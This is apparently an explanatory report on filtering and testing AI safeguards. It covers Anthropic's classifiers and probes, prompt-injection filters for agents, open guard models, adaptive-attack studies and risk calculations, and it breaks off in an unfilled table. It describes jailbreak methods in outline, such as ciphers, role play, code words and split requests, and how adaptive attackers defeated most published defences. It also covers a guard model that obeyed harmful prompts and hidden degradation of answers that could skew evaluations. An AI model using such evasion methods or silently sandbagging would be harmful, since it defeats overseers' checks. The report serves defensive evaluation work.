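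Anthropic tried secrecy for a related purpose in June 2026. Its system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5 announced limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing chips or large training systems. Anthropic would make Claude less effective at this work by changing the prompt or adjusting the model internally, without telling the user. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026), who quotes the passage and objects to a model that silently corrupts its replies.

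*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, argues that no clear line separates frontier development from other AI research, including much safety research, and that Anthropic's filters had a history of false alarms. The limits would therefore probably affect more people than Anthropic intended. Researchers also worried that hidden changes would distort evaluations. Someone measuring a model's skill at AI research would get too low a score and might conclude that the model is less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

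By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the hidden limits visible by openly sending affected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). WinBuzzer describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation, but according to the system card, suspected distillation already led to a visible change of model. The defences Anthropic described in October are also mostly visible. They include blocking requests, closing accounts and publishing rules for developers. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may cause more false alarms while Anthropic improves the classifiers.

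The American agencies recognise the problem for evaluations and want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. This helps evaluators the provider knows, but not a student who runs a public test from an ordinary account and whose repetitive questions look much like scraping. Secrecy is easiest to justify when an investigation has already confirmed who is behind the accounts. It is hard to justify when the only evidence is a classifier's score, because people who are wrongly flagged can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

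### What users lose when reasoning is hidden

Hiding traces also makes it harder for honest users to check a model's work. If a tax chatbot gives the wrong amount, a full trace might show that it used last year's rate. A summary may leave that step out, and the final answer alone gives the customer only the number. Researchers also lose material. According to Interconnects, some prominent early work on reasoning models built on Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

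A full trace isn't a complete check either, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its answer. Providers can reduce the loss by training the model to explain its answer without reproducing the trace, as OpenAI says it does. The explanation can list the tax rate, the income and the rule the model applied, and the customer can check each against the official tables. It is less useful for finding out why the model chose the wrong rule.

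## How does real-time input filtering work?

A real-time filter scores a request, compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result, ideally before the user notices a delay. Accurate filters tend to be slow and expensive, so large providers screen all traffic with a cheap filter and pass only suspicious requests to a more accurate one. In Anthropic's tests, this arrangement stopped nearly all attempts to get help with weapons, at a small cost. Filters are much less reliable at detecting instructions hidden in documents.

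### From simple rules to a second model

The filter that needs the least computing power is a set of rules. Software first normalises the text, for example by removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters also decode common encodings such as Base64, which turns text into a string that people can't read. The software then searches for known phrases, usually in less than a millisecond. A rule matches only wordings that someone has thought of, so a paraphrase gets past it. It can also block an article in which a journalist quotes a well-known jailbreak.

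A small classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise wordings that aren't on any list. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper by the developers of one such filter, reports a median time of 14 milliseconds for that filter and 37 for another small model. These classifiers often miss context. Many can read only a few pages at a time, and an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless.

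A probe reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model processes text. It works like the logistic regression in the loan example, with the activations as its inputs and the log-odds as its score. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports a delay of about 63 microseconds. However, only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't add its own probe. Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that existing designs performed poorly on long inputs. New designs solved that problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well on other kinds of input. Google now uses probes in Gemini, and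 the team got the best accuracy for a given cost by pairing them with a second language model.

That second model acts as a judge. It receives a written policy with each request and decides whether the request complies, so the provider can change the policy without retraining the model. A judge can also consider an explanation, such as the programmer's statement that she owns the shop, though it can't check whether this is true. It is usually the slowest option, especially if it reasons before it answers. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two guards on the same data, one with reasoning and one without, and found that reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Na adds that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

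A language model used as a judge can also follow a harmful request instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that two guard models sometimes did this. One of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, did so in 13.6% of its responses.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, and gives the user's total wait as

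L = T(input filter) + T(model) + T(output filter) + 2 · T(network)

If each of the two filters takes 30 milliseconds, each of the two network trips takes 20 milliseconds, and the model takes five seconds to write its full answer, the total is 5.1 seconds. The filters and network add only 0.1 seconds, but the output filter keeps the user from seeing anything until the answer is complete. Without that filter, the first words might appear after half a second. A provider can avoid most of this delay by running the input filter alongside the model and checking the answer token by token as it is generated.

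### Thresholds and responses

Providers can set a different threshold for each category because mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that a request is forbidden, M the cost of missing a forbidden request and A the cost of stopping an honest one. Stopping the request is the better choice if p · M is greater than (1 − p) · A, which means

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a request for insults is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. If missing a request for a weapon is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

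The formula works only if one in five requests that score 20% is forbidden, and scores often aren't that reliable. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports that both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds. Providers therefore have to choose thresholds by testing them on traffic like their own.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a biology filter so broad that it blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this was deliberate, and the filter included a safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the filter, which reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%. Raising the filter's threshold would also have reduced interventions, but it would have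 let more of the dangerous requests through. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no detection rate.

The provider also has to decide what to do with a flagged request. Logging it doesn't inconvenience anyone, but the user still gets the answer, so logging suits abuses that take many requests, such as scraping. A warning lets honest users rephrase their requests, but it also gives dishonest users a chance to reword theirs. Blocking prevents the harm from requests that are correctly flagged, but it also denies an answer to customers whose requests are flagged by mistake.

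Routing a flagged request to a weaker model is a compromise between blocking it and letting the original model answer. In conversations with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 may answer flagged biology questions and Opus 4.8 may answer flagged cybersecurity questions, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice and can choose to have the conversation pause instead. API developers have to set up the switch themselves. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Routing makes false alarms less disruptive, but it protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

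### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Their rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The rules on permitted content keep the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

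A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers to match the rules. Software translates these examples, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks, and contractors supply harmless requests. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and produce new training data without waiting for real attacks.

The first generation had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One read the user's input. The other read only the model's output and estimated at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer mid-sentence. For the later, usable version, the team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that refusals could rise by at most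 0.5 percentage points on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of those invited, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. One seemed to succeed, but it exploited a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

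The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no provider could have used it. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and had more rules on permitted content. Generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its own training and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

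These results came from two systems. People had attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, but the version with few refusals had faced only generated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role play and replacing sensitive words with harmless ones.

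The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have fixed a weakness once it noticed the attacks. However, a real attacker would not be limited to a week.

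### Judging the question and answer together

Classifiers that check the input and output separately can miss attacks that depend on both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model use code words, so that dangerous chemicals appeared in the answer as "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the answer can't link the code words to the chemicals.

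Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but computing costs rose by 50% because a larger model now had to read every answer.

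A cascade brings the cost down by using an expensive filter only where a cheap one sees a reason to. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap filter, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of traffic that the cheap filter passes on. The average cost is

c = c₁ + f · c₂

As an invented example, suppose the first filter uses 1% as much compute as the model, the second uses 50%, and the first sends 5% of traffic to the second. The cascade then uses 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5% as much compute as the model, compared with 50% if the second filter checked everything. The first filter can raise many false alarms because the second checks them before anyone gets a refusal. However, if the first filter misses an attack, the attack never reaches the second.

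Anthropic's first cascade used a first-stage classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier needs 1 unit of compute to screen all traffic, the cascade needs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The best way to save more was therefore to reduce the first stage's compute. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the total to about 0.055 units, an eightfold saving that matches the one they report.

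Training the probe raised a further problem. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would teach the probe to suspect harmless openings. The team therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position t by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with an averaged score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. This directs the training to the passages that look harmful, and the averaging keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

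When the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. With scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the exchange would be allowed if the threshold were 0. Combining the scores works better than using the classifier alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

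### What the new system achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a break as serious if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
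| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 28 times less than separate classifiers. Switching to a newer classifier model cut computation threefold by itself, so the cascade accounts for only part of the reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the system's computation at roughly 1% of Claude Opus 4's.

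Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the filter on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and describes it as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the table shows that a later version of Anthropic's separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new design. Chemists probably get more refusals than average, since most people never ask about dangerous chemicals and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions.

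The final system underwent about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The one serious break took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to show that the probe made the system safer. At the break rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence for judging input and output together is stronger. The three systems that do so had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the rate for separate classifiers. This comparison is rough because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

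The result also depends on who is attacking. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. All these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, where few customers have a legitimate reason to ask for the most dangerous details.

### Filtering documents and tool results

To stop prompt injection, a filter has to check the external text a model processes as well as the user's messages. External text is harder to check because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the task. "Send the invoice to this address" is normal in an email that the user wants an assistant to act on, but suspicious in a product review. A filter that receives only the text of the email or review has no record of what the user asked for.

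Many harmless documents also contain instructions. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical manuals. Contracts are even harder to filter, since they consist largely of instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven filters on contracts and found none usable. Some flagged nearly everything, others flagged almost nothing, and none was clearly better than a simple list of search patterns. A contract's score after the researchers planted an attack depended strongly on its original score.

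False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because agents read so much. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of tool results and an agent reads 50 during a task, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Each false alarm may stop the task.

Zhuowen Liu measured this in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), using two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task to collect harmless results, then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls again. The table also includes BIPIA, an older test with attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. The last three columns give the share of attacks that each filter caught when Liu set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts.

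| Filter | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms, default threshold | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

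PIGuard was the best filter on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it gave the tool reply "Password updated." the highest possible score. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught these no more often than attacks it had not been trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks, but it did include documents and tool results with planted instructions. The form of the training texts therefore seems to matter more than the particular attacks in them.

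Labelling the source of a text can reduce a filter's false alarms. One filter, Sheltron, accepts such labels, and its false-alarm rate on τ-bench results fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results instead of "other". Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool result. The models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent collections, fewer than the best specialised filters did.

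Even the good results are probably too favourable, because Liu used published attacks that didn't adapt to the filters and chose each filter's threshold on the same texts it was tested on. *From Detection to Decision* used a different mixture of attacks and found that its filters caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of them at the same false positive rate. It concluded that none was suitable for automatic blocking. Liu recommends combining these filters with designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that plans its actions.

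### Open guard models and cloud services

A company that can't build its own classifiers can download a guard model, a model trained to screen requests and answers. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Some of the prompts came from published collections, and Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

| Guard model | Forbidden prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
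|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young concludes that all ten models did much worse on new prompts, perhaps because their training data contained the published ones. But the two sets aren't directly comparable. More than a third of the published prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a permissive model automatically scores worse on the new set. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 blocked about a fifth of the forbidden prompts in both sets, while Qwen3Guard's rate fell from about 90% to about a third.

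Some of Young's labels are also debatable. One example of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and an honest employee might well ask it. Llama Guard may have scored low partly because it has a different purpose. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper by the developers of a competing model, lists Llama Guard as covering harmful content but not jailbreaks.

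Guard models also differ in how often they flag harmless text that looks like an attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested them on harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of prompt injection. IBM's Granite flagged 10.6% of them, Qwen3Guard 3.5%, Llama Guard 4 2.7% and Llama Guard 3 0.9%. A company that serves programmers, who often use such words, might therefore choose a different model than a company that runs a homework helper.

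A large general-purpose model can filter inputs without special training. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers other media as well as text, the general-purpose model MiMo-V2.5 scored 91.9, ahead of the best specialised guard, OmniGuard-7B, at 86.0. But MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as OmniGuard-7B, so using it to check every message would be expensive.

A company can use a cloud moderation service instead of running its own guard model. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), OpenAI's service assigns text to categories such as hate or violence, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also rates severity, and Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores qualities such as toxicity and insult. Such categories are better suited to detecting abusive comments than polite requests for help with a break-in.

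There is little independent evidence on how well these services resist attacks. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and Liu tested only filters that researchers can download. To compare the services, a customer would have to get the providers' permission and run the same test prompts through each one.

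## How should a filter be tested?

A provider should test a filter with attackers who know how it works and adapt to it, and with enough legitimate requests to measure how often it wrongly blocks them. Many published tests only replay a fixed list of known attacks. When researchers attacked 12 defences more thoroughly in 2025, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were close to zero.

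### Why a fixed list of attacks is too easy

The quickest test is to run a public collection of attacks through the filter and count how many get past. The test is easy to repeat, so it can show that an update has made a filter worse. But it overstates how well the filter would do against a real attacker. The collection contains attacks that worked on some earlier model, and the filter's developers have often trained it on these attacks or similar ones. In Liu's tests, for example, PIGuard did far better on a collection that was partly in its training data than on another. A real attacker can also change a failed attempt and send it again.

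Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years ago, when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of language models are now worse in this respect than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. Researchers who go beyond a fixed list of attacks usually run a generic attack program with little computing power, without adapting it to the defence.

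### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the defences, they used a program that proposed an input, observed the response and improved the input over many rounds. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
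| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Fixed attacks from the same benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

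The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset that allowed a comparison, the participants together succeeded in 100% of cases and the search program in 69%. The 100% is for the whole group, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They had ample computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a real attacker would need. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The 12 defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which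 had withstood thousands of hours of attack before anyone broke them.

Later work mostly supports the finding. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines another jailbreak defence, reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, after making three changes to an attack used in the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

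It's less clear whether the finding extends to defences that use fixed rules outside the model to control which tool calls an agent can make, instead of judging the text it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for these defences and says nobody yet knows whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It tested one such defence against an adaptive attacker in 30 scenarios, and the attacker never managed to authorise an action, even with inside knowledge of the system.

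### Planning the test

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for a developer. The first is to turn a general policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that a test can check. The requirement should name the attackers it covers and any assumptions about them. For example, a developer might require that a person without hacking experience, using one account for two weeks, can't get working attack code.

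The developer then lists the safeguards. AISI distinguishes those that stop harmful answers, those that deny attackers access, and those that maintain the protection over time, such as repairs after someone reports a jailbreak. Next, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement and plans regular retests. Finally, the developer writes a justification based on all this and shows it to outsiders for criticism. AISI also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess it.

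Testers must state what the attacker knows. The usual assumption in computer security is that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and attackers can work out a good deal from the system's behaviour. In tests of MELON, knowledge of the defence raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a later defence, specifies an attacker who has a description of the defence and can see which tool calls it blocked, but can't see inside the model.

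The number of tries an attacker gets matters just as much, because a defence that survives ten tries may fail on the eleventh. *AttriGuard* gives its attacker 200 tries at each case, while *Composable Trust for Language Models* gives 10. One well-known attack program uses 256,000 queries to optimise a single short piece of text.

Programs can make far more attempts than people, but people still find attacks that programs miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, or 80 years on one processor, along with testing by experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the nonprofit's comparison of the two approaches on four leading models. FAR.AI used published techniques to build 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, which it ran against each model. Random search accounted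 for only 63 of the 448 universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 and 18 of the 249 found for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Grading, honest users and repairs

Testers need a rubric for deciding when an attack has succeeded. A model can appear to comply but give a vague or wrong answer, so counting every answer that isn't a refusal exaggerates the danger. A better rubric scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards). Testers often use another model to grade the answers because there are too many to read. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool such graders too, so specialists should check at least a sample.

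The test also needs two kinds of legitimate requests. Ordinary traffic shows how often the filter interrupts a typical customer, and difficult but honest requests show how often it interrupts people such as chemists and security staff. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It acknowledges that they can also inconvenience honest users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. The tenfold increase doesn't by itself show that the filter improved, because a filter that blocked more of everything could produce the same result.

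OpenAI has a way to forecast, before a release, how often a new model will produce forbidden content. It takes real conversations with an older model, from users who allow this, and has the new model write a new final reply. A provider could similarly replay conversations through a new filter and have people check whether the requests it blocks are legitimate.

A filter needs a new test whenever the model or its safeguards change. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The old jailbreaks show whether earlier repairs still work, but a filter can block them all and miss a new one.

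AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows why testers should check fixes to a model's safeguards. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

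AISI's capability tests do not measure how hard it is to get past a filter. In December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network, but AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result shows what an attacker might gain by getting past a filter.

### Three calculations

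When malicious requests are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10 million requests are malicious, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags about 10,095 requests, and less than 1% of those are malicious. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

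The second calculation concerns a test in which no attack succeeds. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. After 30, it could be about 10%. *Composable Trust for Language Models* used 30 scenarios, but it also checked its guarantee by working through every possible case.

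The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a filter flags at most one legitimate request in 100,000, a tester would need to run about 300,000 legitimate requests with no false alarms. A test set of 1,000 harmless prompts is far too small to show this.

The third calculation shows what a low success rate means for a persistent attacker. OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra found an average success rate of 0.2% for extracting reasoning from an earlier request. If someone makes 500 independent attempts at that rate, the probability of at least one success is

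1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts often aren't independent. The average could be 0.2% because one request in 500 always gets through and the other 499 never do. An attacker who wants an answer to one of those 499 could then repeat that request 500 times and get nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

Dependence also weakens the 3/n rule. A thousand rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks. Even when the attacks are independent, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in 1,000 random attacks, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate of such attacks but can't rule out an unpublished technique.

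### Choosing a metric

| Metric | What it helps to judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | whether a new filter is better than an old one against the same attacks | the result depends on the mix of attacks, and attackers can retry |
| Hours or cost to first break | how much work an attacker needs to do | skilled testers are faster than most attackers, and others can reuse a break for nothing |
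| Universality | whether one discovery opens up a whole subject | testers use different definitions |
| Quality of the harmful answer | how much the attacker gains | grading takes expertise, and an expert can miss an error that would make the instructions fail |

A filter can have a low average failure rate even when an attacker can get past it on every request. Suppose testers try ten strategies on each of 100 forbidden requests, and exactly one strategy works for each request. The average attack success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten strategies gets an answer every time, so the worst-case rate is 100%. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports the worst case for its jailbreak evaluation and the average for its prompt injection tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The average is a suitable measure for scraping, but requests for dangerous instructions call for the worst case.

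The time to a first break better reflects an attacker's effort. AISI's testers took minutes to find universal jailbreaks for earlier models and several hours for later ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This is progress, but several hours is still not long for a determined attacker. The time also depends partly on luck, so a test should report the times of several testers.

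FAR.AI measures the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak in dollars. Its search cost about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for those models at more than $14,200. The figures are comparable because FAR.AI ran the same search on all four models. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 show why. AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model before its launch, while FAR.AI found none with its basic attacks. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses AISI reported, and AISI had not limited itself to the attacks on FAR.AI's list.

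"Universal" also has no agreed meaning. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Anthropic's first bounty programme required a jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its questions. A jailbreak that worked on eight out of ten requests would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's.

### From testing hours to a risk estimate

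A provider can't judge whether a model is safe enough to release from a metric alone, even a well-chosen one. If testers need 20 hours to get past the safeguards, the provider still has to judge whether 20 hours would deter the people it is worried about. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to connect test results to a judgement about whether the model is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a particular setting.

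The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer completes and how long they spend evading the safeguards. The results give a curve, E(r), which is the time needed to evade the safeguards on r requests.

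Testing stops if the provider keeps banning the testers' accounts, so the main test doesn't ban anyone. Instead, testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time needed to replace each lost account to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If that takes two days and a tester would have lost four accounts, the developer adds eight days.

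The next step is to estimate how the extra time affects an attacker's chances. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would complete per week with an unprotected model. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q weeks, and with them they take r/Q + E(r) weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the same progress in both cases:

p(protected) after r/Q + E(r) weeks = p(unprotected) after r/Q weeks

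where p is the probability of success. As an invented example, suppose a novice can spend eight weeks on an attempt and would complete ten requests a week with an unprotected model. The red team finds that evading the safeguards for 40 requests takes four weeks. The novice therefore gets only as far in eight weeks as they would have got in four without safeguards. If specialists expect 20 attempts a year, the results might look like this:

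| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year | Increase over no AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
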